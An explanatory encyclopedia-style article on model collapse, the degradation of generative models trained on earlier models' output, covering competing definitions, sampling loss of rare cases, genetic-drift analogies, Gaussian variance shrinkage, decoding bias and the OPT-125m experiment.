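# Model collapse: what happens when generative models are trained on the output of earlier models

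## What model collapse is and how it has been defined

Model collapse is the deterioration of generative models that train on the output of earlier generative models. Models that produce text or images learn from very large collections of examples, many of them from the web, where people now also publish generated text and images. A company that gathers a new training set there will collect some of this output along with human work, and the old model's errors can pass into the new one. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give the term's loose meaning as a decline in performance as developers train successive models on more and more generated data. Researchers broadly agree that this can happen, but they disagree about how bad it gets, under what conditions, and which results should be called model collapse.

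### Generative models and what they can lose

A generative model learns what some kind of data looks like and then produces new examples of it. The data come from a distribution, which is the set of all possible examples together with the probability of each. Nobody can write down the distribution of English sentences or of photographs of faces, so developers work from a finite set of examples. They fit a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its probabilities match those examples as well as possible. Sampling the model means drawing new examples at random according to those probabilities, so likely examples appear often and unlikely ones rarely.

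As a simple example, suppose someone measures the heights of the adults in a town, finds an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 cm, and assumes that heights follow a bell curve, also called a Gaussian. The model consists of those two numbers. Fitting the model means computing them, and sampling from it means drawing new heights at random from the curve. A large language model has billions of such numbers. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and generates text by drawing one token after another.

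The tail of a distribution consists of its rare cases. In the height model, the tail includes people over two metres tall, who make up about one in 740. In text, it includes obscure facts, minority dialects and odd turns of phrase, which are individually rare but very numerous.

Researchers judge a model by its test loss, which is its average error on human data held out from training. For language models, the error at each token is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average error, and lower values of both measures are better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

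Average test loss can improve, though, even when a model gets much worse on rare cases. Suppose 1 percent of a text collection is tail material, and a model has a loss of 4 on that part and 2 on the rest, giving a test loss of 2.02. If its successor has a loss of 8 on the tail and 1.95 on the rest, the test loss falls to 2.01. For this reason, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate "population risk", the expected loss over all human data, from "tail risk", the expected loss on the rare cases alone.

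### The loop from model to data to model

The process behind model collapse starts when a developer trains a model on human data, samples new data from it and puts them in the next model's training set. One such round is called a generation. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe the general case, in which each new training set combines a share α from the newest model, a share β from the data that the previous generation used and a share γ from the original human source, which add up to 1. Their theorems cover only the case in which all data come from a single step.

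Most later experiments use one of three regimes, which Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, compare side by side:

- **Replacement:** each model trains only on data generated by the model before it.
- **Accumulation:** each model trains on the original human data plus all data generated since.
- **Accumulation with a fixed budget:** all data stay in the pool, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size from it.

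The difference is large after even a few rounds. Suppose there are 1,000 human items and every model generates 1,000 more. The tenth model's training set then contains no human items under replacement, all 1,000 among 10,000 items under accumulation, and about 100 under a fixed budget of 1,000 items. Kazdan and colleagues added the fixed budget because developers may not be able to afford training on a pool that grows without end. Developers can also add fresh human data, newly collected at each generation, to any of these three schemes.

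### Where the idea came from

In May 2023, Shumailov and colleagues posted a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, in which they asked what would happen to later GPT models once language models had written much of the text online. Announcing the work on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they wrote that a model trained on Mozart will produce something like Mozart without the sparkle, which they called "Salieri". They asked what the fifth or sixth generation would sound like if Salieri then trained the next model, and so on. They also credited the writer Ted Chiang, who had already compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web and noted that copies of copies get worse.

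The researchers first called model collapse "model dementia", but dropped that name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. They took the preprint's title from five suggestions by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

The blog post claims that text becomes garbage within a few generations, which is much stronger than what the article that followed in *Nature* in July 2024 claims. In the article, Shumailov and colleagues still call the defects irreversible, but they also report that language models trained on generated text could learn some of the underlying task.

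A group based mainly at Rice University studied the same loop in image models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) concluded that without enough fresh human data in each generation, either the quality or the variety of the output must decline. They posted the first version on 4 July 2023, weeks after the preprint on text. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spread because farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other cattle. In Rice University's *Breaking MAD*, they say they find this term more apt than "model collapse". The press has used both terms, but "model collapse" is now more common.

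### The original definition and its two stages

In *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as "a degenerative process affecting generations of learned generative models", in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation. In early model collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much smaller variance (a measure of spread). In the height example, people over two metres become scarcer in the generated towns during the early stage, while the average height stays about the same. By the late stage, nearly everyone might be 174 cm tall.

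The 2023 preprint describes the late stage a little differently, as one in which the model "entangles" different modes of the original distribution. A mode is a peak in the distribution, meaning a common kind of example. A model of handwritten digits that has entangled its modes might draw shapes halfway between a 3 and an 8. Entanglement differs from shrinking variance, and detecting it would take a different measurement.

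Neither wording sets a threshold for how much of the tail a model must lose before it has collapsed. Alemohammad and colleagues are more exact, calling a sequence of models MAD if the expected distance between the model's distribution and the human one grows with the generation number. An experimenter can compute this, but the definition leaves open whether the growth has to continue forever, which later caused problems.

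Model collapse is different from mode collapse, in which a single model, typically a generative adversarial network, fails to produce some of the common kinds of example in its training data. Mode collapse requires neither generated data nor a loop. Xie and Hu also distinguish model collapse from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while it learns a new task, and from data poisoning, which, unlike model collapse, requires an attacker to plant harmful training examples on purpose.

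### Eight definitions in 28 papers

By March 2025, researchers were using the term "model collapse" well beyond its original meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and recorded by hand which definition each one used, whether stated or implied. They found eight different definitions. Many of the papers had no explicit definition, even by a lenient standard that accepted any formula or any precise description of the failure that did not depend on the results.

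| Family | Definition | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Rising test loss | Catastrophic increase | Test loss gets rapidly and severely worse; authors often leave "catastrophic" undefined |
| Rising test loss | Any increase | Test loss is higher than it would be with human data alone |
| Rising test loss | Unbounded increase | Test loss grows without limit over the generations |
| Deformed distribution | Vanishing variance | Outputs become more and more alike, until they are nearly identical |
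| Deformed distribution | Lost or merged modes | Common kinds of example drop out or blur together |
| Deformed distribution | Lost tails | Rare cases drop out |
| Deformed distribution | Hallucinated data | Models produce things that the human source never would |
| Changed scaling | Different scaling law | Test loss no longer falls with more training data in the way it does for human data |

The last row needs a word of explanation. A scaling law is a regularity that links a model's test loss to quantities such as the amount of training data: more data, lower loss, at a fairly predictable rate. Kazdan and colleagues attribute this usage to Dohmatob and colleagues, for whom collapse is a worsening of that curve when generated data take the place of human data. A model can "collapse" in this sense while being better than its predecessor. It has merely gained less from its extra data than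 it should have. (Schaeffer and colleagues list the scaling definition under deformed distributions as well, but it fits there poorly.)

In practice, a model can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. An unbounded increase in test loss can be harmless if it is slow enough. Kazdan and colleagues studied one simple statistical model whose test loss grows without limit, but at a rate they call too "glacial" to matter in practice. Conversely, a loss that triples in two generations and then stays constant is disastrous even though it is bounded. Lost tails can leave the test loss almost unchanged, as in the arithmetic above. Hallucinated data are in a sense the opposite of lost tails, because the model adds cases where the human distribution has none.

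The meaning of "collapse" can also change within a single paper. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of *The Curse of Recursion*, which describes collapse as the loss of tails and the entangling of modes. However, its theorem on Gaussians shows the distribution moving further from the original because its mean drifts, and its language-model experiment counts as collapse mainly because later models write text that the first model would never have written. All of these are real defects, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

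Schaeffer and colleagues, who compiled the list of eight definitions, have taken a side in the debate. They argue in the same paper that the danger of model collapse has been overstated, and some of them also co-wrote papers that they classify. They concede that others might sort the literature differently. An earlier and shorter list by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, includes "collapse to uniformity", which has no obvious place among the eight. Kazdan and colleagues take the word "collapse" literally and reserve it for models that deteriorate until they are useless, which is close to "catastrophic increase" and about as hard to define precisely. Schaeffer and colleagues' main finding, that people were using one term for outcomes that need different measurements, does not depend on the exact count.

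### The dispute over one error curve

An experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues is the clearest example of how this affects the evidence. They trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces. At each later generation, they sampled 70,000 new faces from the latest model, added them to a growing pool, and trained a new model from scratch on the pool and all the original photographs. This is accumulation, as defined above. They scored each model with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A higher FID means the generated faces are further from the real ones.

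Schaeffer and colleagues report that the FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues had interpreted their own result as a failure, writing that keeping the original photographs "only delays the inevitable degradation" of the models. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reprinted the same figure in an appendix, saw the curve flatten at a relatively low error and took this as support for their claim that accumulation avoids collapse altogether.

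Nobody disputed the data, and Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differing definitions. The Rice group counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues required error to increase without bound. This explanation is mostly right but slightly too simple. The Rice group's formal definition requires a distance that *grows* with each generation, so a curve that has gone flat no longer meets it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues are not quite consistent either. They use "model collapse" to mean notably worsening error in their experiments, and error that goes to infinity only in their theory section.

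The curve covers only about six generations, too few to show either that a plateau will last or that decline is inevitable. Alemohammad and colleagues also measured recall, an estimate of how much of the variety in the real photographs the model can still produce, and found that it fell. A reader who cares mainly about variety would therefore see a loss regardless of how the FID changed in later generations.

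In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), the Rice group later called MADness "mitigated" if the error levels off above that of the first model, and "prevented" only if later models are at least as good as the first. By these definitions, MADness is mitigated in the face generators, provided that the plateau holds, and both sides could accept that description.

The definition of model collapse also determines whom it affects most. Schaeffer and colleagues note that hallucinated facts would be especially harmful to search companies, whereas the loss of rare cases could most harm marginalised groups, whose language and circumstances are already underrepresented in the data.

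Three outcomes therefore need separate names. *Rising loss* is an increase in test loss over the generations, and whether the increase continues or levels off matters a great deal. *Lost tails* means that rare cases, and with them variety, disappear from the models' output. *Weaker scaling* means that additional training data improve a model less than the same amount of human data would. Evidence about one outcome does not carry over to the others. As of March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that connected the definitions other than rising loss to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. A proof that the loss stays bounded when old data are kept therefore did not show whether the tails survived.

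## How finite sampling removes rare cases

When each model's output replaces the previous training data, rare cases disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly. A model that gives each item exactly its probability in the training set makes no errors of its own, but the next training set is a finite sample of its output and can miss rare items. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and treat it as the primary cause of model collapse. The resulting loss of rare cases is sampling loss, which requires neither a preference for common items nor an optimization target.

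### One missed draw is enough

Suppose an item has probability q and the next training set consists of n independent draws. Each draw misses the item with probability 1 − q, so all n miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. If the item occurs once among n training examples, q is 1/n and the chance of missing it is about 37 percent for any large n. If it occurs five times, the chance is below 1 percent. A bigger collection does not change the 37 percent, because it also brings in new, rarer items.

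A model that has never seen an item gives it probability zero. It cannot generate the item, so no later model can learn it either.

A tiny example makes the process easier to follow. The human data are ten words, and every generation draws ten new words from the model before it. One possible run goes like this:

| Generation | apple | pear | fig | quince |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
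| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, quince had a 35 percent chance of disappearing (0.9^10), and the chance of losing at least one of the two rare words was 59 percent. Fig doubled by chance, which cut its risk in the next round to 11 percent, but it then fell back to one copy and soon vanished. A word with one copy in a sample will have one copy in the next on average, and it can recover from any low count except zero.

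### Why one item must take over in the end

"Apple" and "pear" can also disappear. The run is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Here the state is the list of counts. If all ten words are "apple", the process is in an absorbing state, which it can never leave, because the model gives "apple" probability 1 and the next ten words are "apple" too.

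Every mixed state, by contrast, has some chance of becoming a single-word state in one step. If six of the ten words are "apple", the chance that all ten draws give "apple" is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. Single-word states are therefore the only absorbing states. Because there are finitely many mixed states, the chance of moving from a mixed state to a single-word state never falls below some positive minimum, so the chain eventually reaches a single-word state with probability 1.

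The probability that a word ends up as the only one left equals its starting share of the data. This is because its expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, and its final share must be either 0 or 1. Apple is the only word left in half of runs, and quince in one run in ten. A word that makes up a millionth of the data disappears in all but one run in a million.

Shumailov and colleagues extend this argument to models in general. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so any model has a finite number of possible settings, and the chain argument applies if the model can represent a single outcome with certainty. The extension is correct but weak, because even a small neural network has so many possible settings that knowing it will eventually collapse doesn't help predict when. Most language models also give every token at least a small positive probability, so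 they meet the certainty condition only approximately.

In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) uses a different proof, based on the martingale convergence theorem, to cover general distributions as well as discrete and Gaussian ones. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like the word's share described above. The theorem states that a martingale confined to a fixed range must settle to a limit. A word's share can settle only at 0 or 1, where resampling no longer changes it.

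### The same process in genetics

Population geneticists have studied this process for about a century. In the Wright–Fisher model, a population has a fixed number of gene copies, and each copy in the next generation duplicates a randomly chosen copy from the present one. The variants of a gene, called alleles, change in frequency by chance alone, which is known as genetic drift. An allele reaches fixation when it has replaced all the others.

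Words correspond to alleles, and training examples to gene copies. The match is exact for a unigram model, the simplest language model, which records only how often each word occurs. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves this for the case where generated text replaces the whole collection each time, and also covers partial replacement. In both cases, a rare word's expected share stays constant while chance fluctuations build up around it.

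A collection of text can keep a word but lose the phrases that made it distinctive, because longer sequences disappear more easily than single words. Riis fitted a trigram model, which works with sequences of three words, to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and ran ten generations of 120,000 tokens each. Rare three-word sequences vanished, so the model fell back on shorter contexts and its text became more generic.

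Several groups independently found the connection to genetic drift. In 2012, before most work on deep generative models, *Structural Drift* applied genetic drift to chains of learners in which each learns from the previous one's output. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, interpret the loss of diversity in language models as fixation by drift. They point out that image models differ because they work in a nearly continuous space, where no output is strictly impossible. For such models, researchers usually study the Gaussian version of the problem.

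In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) tested how closely trained networks follow the Wright–Fisher model. Two small sequence generators assigned some probability to items they had never seen and lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts. An image autoencoder concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. The Wright–Fisher model is therefore a baseline from which real networks can depart in either direction.

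### The Gaussian case: variance that shrinks while its average stays put

In the height model, the curve narrows rather than losing separate items. Each generation draws n heights from the latest curve, computes their mean and variance, and uses these two numbers to define the next curve. The variance estimate is the usual unbiased one, which divides by n − 1 and is correct on average.

Because the estimate is unbiased, the expected variance, which is the average over all possible runs, never changes. Shumailov and colleagues prove, however, that the variance within a single run goes to zero with probability 1.

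Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1 (a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n − 1). With n = 100, the factor is typically about 14 percent away from 1. Because the factors multiply, percentage rises and falls of equal size do not cancel. A rise of 14 percent followed by a fall of 14 percent leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the original variance, a loss of 2 percent in two generations.

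Taking the logarithm of the variance turns these products into sums. On average, the logarithm falls by about 1/(n − 1) per generation, or 1/99 when n = 100. Halving the variance lowers its logarithm by 0.69, so this takes about 69 generations in a typical run. By then, the standard deviation of heights has fallen from 10 cm to about 7 cm. After 500 generations, it is typically below 1 cm.

The average variance over runs can stay constant only because a few runs end with enormous variances while most shrink toward zero. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated a version in which the mean is known and only the variance is estimated, with n = 100, a true variance of 1 and 10,000 runs. After 100 generations, about 10 percent of the runs had a variance below 0.05. After 500 generations, more than 70 percent did. The largest variance exceeded 10,000,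 and the average squared error of the variance was over 12,000. A single run with a variance of 10,000 adds about 10,000 to that average, so one or a few runs produced almost all of the error.

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should define model collapse by what happens with high probability rather than by expected error. This is sensible, since a developer trains one sequence of models and never sees the average over thousands of possible sequences.

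Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give an upper bound on how long the narrowing can take. If the original standard deviation is σ, the probability that it still exceeds ε after k generations is at most (σ/ε)·exp(−k/(4n − 1)). For n = 100, the standard deviation therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of falling to a tenth of its original value within about 2,100 generations. The bound is not tight, so the true time is shorter, but both grow in proportion to n.

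### The wandering mean

The estimated mean also changes. With a standard deviation of 10 cm and n = 100, the average height in a new sample typically differs from the model's average by 1 cm. The next model is fitted to the new average, and nothing in the process corrects it towards 170 cm. Each generation adds σ²/n to the expected squared distance from the original mean, so after k generations it is kσ²/n, which grows without limit.

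This explains the other half of the Gaussian theorem of Shumailov and colleagues, which states that the expected squared distance between the model and the original distribution goes to infinity. They measure it with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which for two bell curves has one part for the difference in means and another for the difference in spread. Schaeffer and colleagues show that only the part for the means grows without bound. The tails do vanish, but their loss adds only a limited amount. (Schaeffer and colleagues write that the spread part goes to zero. In fact its expected value approaches twice the original variance, since a curve with no width is some way from a curve with normal width. Their conclusion holds all the same, because this amount is finite.)

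The infinite distance is again an average over runs. The mean moves in smaller steps as the variance shrinks, and Suresh and colleagues prove that it eventually settles in every run. Solving the recursion for large n gives a median final displacement of about 0.8 original standard deviations, regardless of n. In the height example, a typical lineage of models therefore ends with a town where everyone is the same height, about 8 cm above or below the original average.

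### How long total collapse takes

The theorems guarantee that collapse happens, but not how soon. Schaeffer and colleagues find that, in the discrete case, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size n times the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the outcomes. It equals ln K for K equally likely outcomes, so the expected time is then proportional to n·ln K. They report that simulations with uniform starting distributions confirmed this.

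The rule is correct for two outcomes. In that case, the standard equation for drift gives an expected time of exactly 2n times the entropy. *Fixation and consensus times on a network* (Baxter, Blythe and McKane, 2008) uses the same equation. The rule fails for many outcomes, because total collapse takes at most about 2n generations no matter how many outcomes there are.

Suppose the n examples in the human data are all different, which is the most diverse start possible, and each later generation consists of n random copies of examples from the one before. After about 2n generations on average, all examples will be copies of the same original. This estimate comes from tracing each example's ancestors back towards the human data. Two lines of ancestry meet in the same parent with probability 1/n per generation. With k separate lines there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected wait until some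 pair merges is about 2n/(k(k − 1)) generations. Adding these waits from k = n down to k = 2 gives 2n(1 − 1/n), just under 2n. About half of that time is spent waiting for the last two lines to merge.

Biologists write the same number in another form. *Mating system and speciation I* gives 4N generations as the time a neutral mutation takes to spread through a population of effective size N. Each individual carries two gene copies, so 4N is twice the population's 2N copies.

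The exact expected time depends on a quantity that looks like entropy but is different. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is the sum of −p·ln p, whereas the time to total collapse is 2n times the sum of −(1 − p)·ln(1 − p). With two outcomes, 1 − p is simply the other outcome's probability, so the two sums agree. With more outcomes they separate quickly:

| Equally likely outcomes | Expected time to total collapse | 2n times entropy |
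|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39n | 1.39n |
| 10 | 1.90n | 4.61n |
| 100 | 1.99n | 9.21n |
| 50,000 | 2.00n | 21.6n |

For a vocabulary of 50,000 equally common words, the entropy rule therefore gives a figure almost 11 times too high. Once there are more than a few dozen possible outcomes, greater entropy does not postpone collapse further, although Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the very large entropy of text, images and video does.

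Their main practical point still holds, because the limit on the number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to n. They estimate the stock of public human text at around a quadrillion tokens. If every generation drew a sample that large, total collapse would take about two quadrillion generations, which is too many to be a practical concern. But n is the size of the sample that each generation draws, not the amount of text in the world. A group that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on 1,000 of its own outputs has an n of 1,000 and a limit of about 2,000 generations.

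### Rare items go much earlier

Schaeffer and colleagues also write that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. This is true only if "onset" excludes the loss of tails, which Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. An item with one copy has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first generation, whether the sample has a thousand items or a quadrillion. The chance that it is gone rises to 53 percent after two generations, 84 percent after ten and about 98 percent after a hundred.

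Suresh and colleagues proved that a word that occurs λ times in the original data is still present after k generations with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). The number of generations before a word disappears is therefore roughly proportional to its original count. They tested the formula on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by generating a million tokens per generation from simple n-gram models. The share of the vocabulary that survived was close to their predictions, even for models of longer word sequences, which the proof does not cover.

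Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, replace the lower bound with an approximation, 1 − exp(−2λ/k), which is more accurate after the first few generations. By this formula, a word with 10 copies has a 50% chance of lasting about 29 generations, and a word with 1,000 copies has the same chance of lasting about 2,900. A rare word's chance of surviving k generations falls roughly as 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the result of Suresh and colleagues as exponential decay, which makes the long-run loss of rare words sound faster than it is.

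Benati and colleagues mainly study when the first outcome disappears. In *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model* (2007), Baxter, Blythe and McKane had derived the mean time to each successive extinction, but their formulas sum over subsets of the outcomes and quickly become too long to compute as the number of outcomes grows. Benati and colleagues found a version that needs only one factor per outcome. They checked it with 1,000 simulations, each with 100 outcomes of unequal frequency and a million samples per generation. The first outcome disappeared after about 46 generations on average, as predicted. Total collapse in the same setting would take close to two million generations.

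Benati and colleagues also trained a small neural network repeatedly on its own predictions of a random process with 30 states. Over 100 repetitions with 100,000 samples per generation, the network lost its first state after 311 generations on average, and the distribution of these times closely matched the formula. Sampling alone therefore explained the timing of the first loss. This was a favourable case, with a small network, plenty of data and a simple task, and they do not claim that sampling is the only cause of collapse elsewhere.

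Measures of overall diversity barely change with these losses. Gilestro uses heterozygosity, the probability that two randomly drawn items differ, which shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation. Suppose a collection starts with a million different sentences and each generation draws a million from the previous one. After 1,000 generations, only about 2,000 of the original sentences are left, but heterozygosity is still about 99.9 percent because two random sentences will almost always differ.

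### How fast samples would have to grow

Since the loss comes from finite samples, larger samples reduce it, and generated data are easy to produce. To work out how much larger the samples must be, Xu and colleagues start with a Gaussian that has a known variance of 1 and an estimated mean. The expected squared error of the latest mean is 1/n for the human sample plus 1/n_t for each generated sample, where n_t is the size of the sample in generation t.

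The sum grows without limit if the sample size n_t is constant or rises in proportion to t, though in the second case it grows very slowly. If n_t grows like t^(1+s) for any positive s, the sum stays finite. Xu and colleagues prove that this faster-than-linear growth is enough for a broad class of models with unbiased estimates. Shumailov and colleagues had already shown this for a Gaussian example in their 2023 preprint.

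Even if the sample grows fast enough to keep the error finite, the error can still be large. Xu and colleagues ran simulations in which the sample size grew in proportion to t^1.1, where t is the generation number. At that rate, the squared error of the Gaussian mean eventually levels off at nearly 12 times that of the first model, and a sample that starts at 100 examples must exceed 400,000 by generation 2,000. Doubling the sample every generation limits the final error to twice the first model's, but the tenth generated sample is then about 1,000 times as large as the original human sample.

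Biased estimates can need more data, because their errors add up in the same direction. Suppose the bias shrinks as 1/n^ρ, where n is the sample size. If ρ is at least 1, as it is for many standard estimators, growth just above linear is still enough. If ρ is smaller, the sample must grow faster than t^(1/ρ), or faster than t² when the bias shrinks as 1/√n. If the bias does not shrink at all, no rate of sample growth is enough.

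Larger samples preserve what the first model learned, but they add no information about the distribution that produced the human data. A later model can still be closer to that distribution by luck. In the simplest Gaussian case, with equal sample sizes, the chance that the second model is closer than the first is about 35 percent, according to a formula from Xu and colleagues. They show that this chance never exceeds one half, however much data the models generate.

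These growth rates also concern a model's estimated parameters, and a schedule that keeps the mean from drifting can still lose rare words. If the first generated sample is as large as the human one, a word that appears once in the human sample has the same 37 percent chance of disappearing in that round, regardless of later sample sizes. Drawing five times as many examples cuts the risk to under 1 percent. If later samples stay that size, the word starts with about five copies and has an even chance of lasting roughly 14 more generations.

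## How model error and biased sampling speed up the loss

Besides losing rare cases to chance in sampling, real models lose them because they fit their data imperfectly and because people seldom sample from a model's unaltered probabilities. These two causes can do far more damage than chance. Chance doesn't change a rare item's expected share of the output, but a setting that favours likely outputs lowers it in every generation.

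### Two errors that more data cannot remove

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) listed imperfect fit as the one main source of error besides finite sampling. A year later, in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues divided imperfect fit into two sources of error.

Functional expressivity error arises when the model family is too limited to match the data, whatever parameters are chosen. Suppose half the adults in a town average 160 cm and the other half 180 cm, each with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and a single bell curve is fitted to everyone. Even with unlimited measurements, the best curve has an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of about 11 cm. It predicts more than three times as many people of about 170 cm as the town has, and it puts 1.3 percent of people above 195 cm, when the true share is 0.07 percent. Expressivity error can therefore produce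 false rare cases as well as remove real ones.

On its own, this error distorts the data only once, because the second model is trained on heights drawn from a bell curve, and another bell curve can match those exactly.

Functional approximation error occurs when the model family contains a good match for the data but training does not find it. Shumailov and colleagues name two possible causes: the training objective and the built-in biases of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps. If developers reuse the same procedure, this error can push every generation in the same direction.

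In the height model, the effects of a small bias add up quickly over generations. Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a model, estimates variance by dividing by n instead of n − 1. With n = 100, this lowers each estimate by 1 percent, and the variance in a typical run halves in about 34 generations instead of 69. Larger samples would shrink this bias, but not one that comes from the training method itself. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimates worsen the loss of diversity, and proposes a correction for deep generative models that slows that loss.

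Such errors can be visible in image models. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of StyleGAN2 face generators, each only on faces generated by the one before, and a cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with every generation. They suspect the pattern comes from the network's architecture. Expressivity error alone would have stopped growing after the first generation, so training or finite sampling presumably amplified the pattern.

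A more flexible model doesn't always solve the problem. It can follow the data more closely, but it can also fit the accidents of its particular sample and pass them on. The errors can also blur categories together. In the 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits. This kind of network compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them. By generation 20, the model's images looked like a mix of all the digits.

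### Why favouring likely outputs cuts the tails

A decoding strategy is a rule for choosing each token from the probabilities that a language model supplies. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compare six of them:

- Pure sampling draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.
- Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature τ below 1 favours likely tokens.
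- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens.
- Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 95 percent.
- Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.
- Beam search extends several candidate texts side by side and keeps the most probable one.

Every strategy here except pure sampling is a form of selection, because it favours some outputs over others. Operators have good reason to use these strategies, because models tend to give a little probability to each of many tokens that make no sense in context, and pure sampling occasionally picks one.

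The drawback becomes clear when the output trains the next model. Suppose the human data contain three outcomes with shares of 70, 25 and 5 percent, and every model learns perfectly and draws unlimited samples, so that only temperature changes the shares.

| Temperature | Generation | Common | Uncommon | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human data | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 72.9% | 23.2% | 3.9% |
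| 0.9 | 5 | 84.3% | 14.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.003% |

At a temperature of 0.5, each generation squares the shares and rescales them to sum to 1. The rare outcome's share falls from 5 percent to 0.45 percent in one generation (0.05² = 0.0025, divided by the squared shares' total of 0.555). Temperatures closer to 1 have the same effect more slowly. After k generations at temperature τ, the original shares are raised to the power 1/τ^k, so ten generations at 0.9 sharpen the distribution as much as one at about 0.35.

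Sharpening also makes less common outcomes more likely to be lost in sampling, because it reduces their share. In 1,000 random draws, an outcome with a 5 percent share is practically certain to appear, but one with a 0.05 percent share has a roughly 60 percent chance of being absent.

Truncation removes rare outcomes more abruptly. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 90 percent would delete the rare outcome in the first generation, because the other two already add up to 95 percent. If the distribution has a long tail, each generation loses the least likely part of what the previous one left. If every model learned perfectly, top-k sampling would remove tokens only in the first generation, since only k tokens would then be left in each context.

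### The OPT-125m experiment

The language-model evidence in the *Nature* article comes from one small model generating text with beam search. Shumailov and colleagues used Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further, on Wikipedia text from wikitext2. Its perplexity on held-out text fell from 115 to 34.

They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, using five-way beam search. They trained the next model on the resulting dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued to generation 9 and repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds. In one version, the later models saw no original data and trained for five epochs, or passes through the data. In the other, each generation also received a random 10 percent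 of the original data and trained for ten epochs.

For the version without original data, the article gives a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, from 34 for the first model to about 54 to 62 for later ones, near the top of the accompanying graph, whose axis runs from 35 to 60. The figures cannot be perplexity levels, because both are below the first model's score and the graph's range. In the version with 10 percent original data, the axis runs only from 32 to 42, and Shumailov and colleagues call the loss minor. The two versions also differ in the number of epochs, so comparing them does not isolate the benefit of keeping human text.

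A perplexity of 62 is still far better than the model's 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models had learned something about Wikipedia from generated text alone.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first fine-tuned model to score the text of its successors. Over the generations, more and more sequences had a high probability under the first model, but a long tail of sequences that it would never have produced also appeared. The later models were writing more typical text while also making new mistakes. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with plausible but muddled text about revival architecture. Generation 1 placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

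To test whether the models that produced the jackrabbits had simply begun to repeat themselves, Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a penalty of 2.0 on repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, so repetition is not the whole cause. The control does not show what unbiased sampling would have done, because a penalty that forces the model away from its most probable continuations is another distortion of its probabilities.

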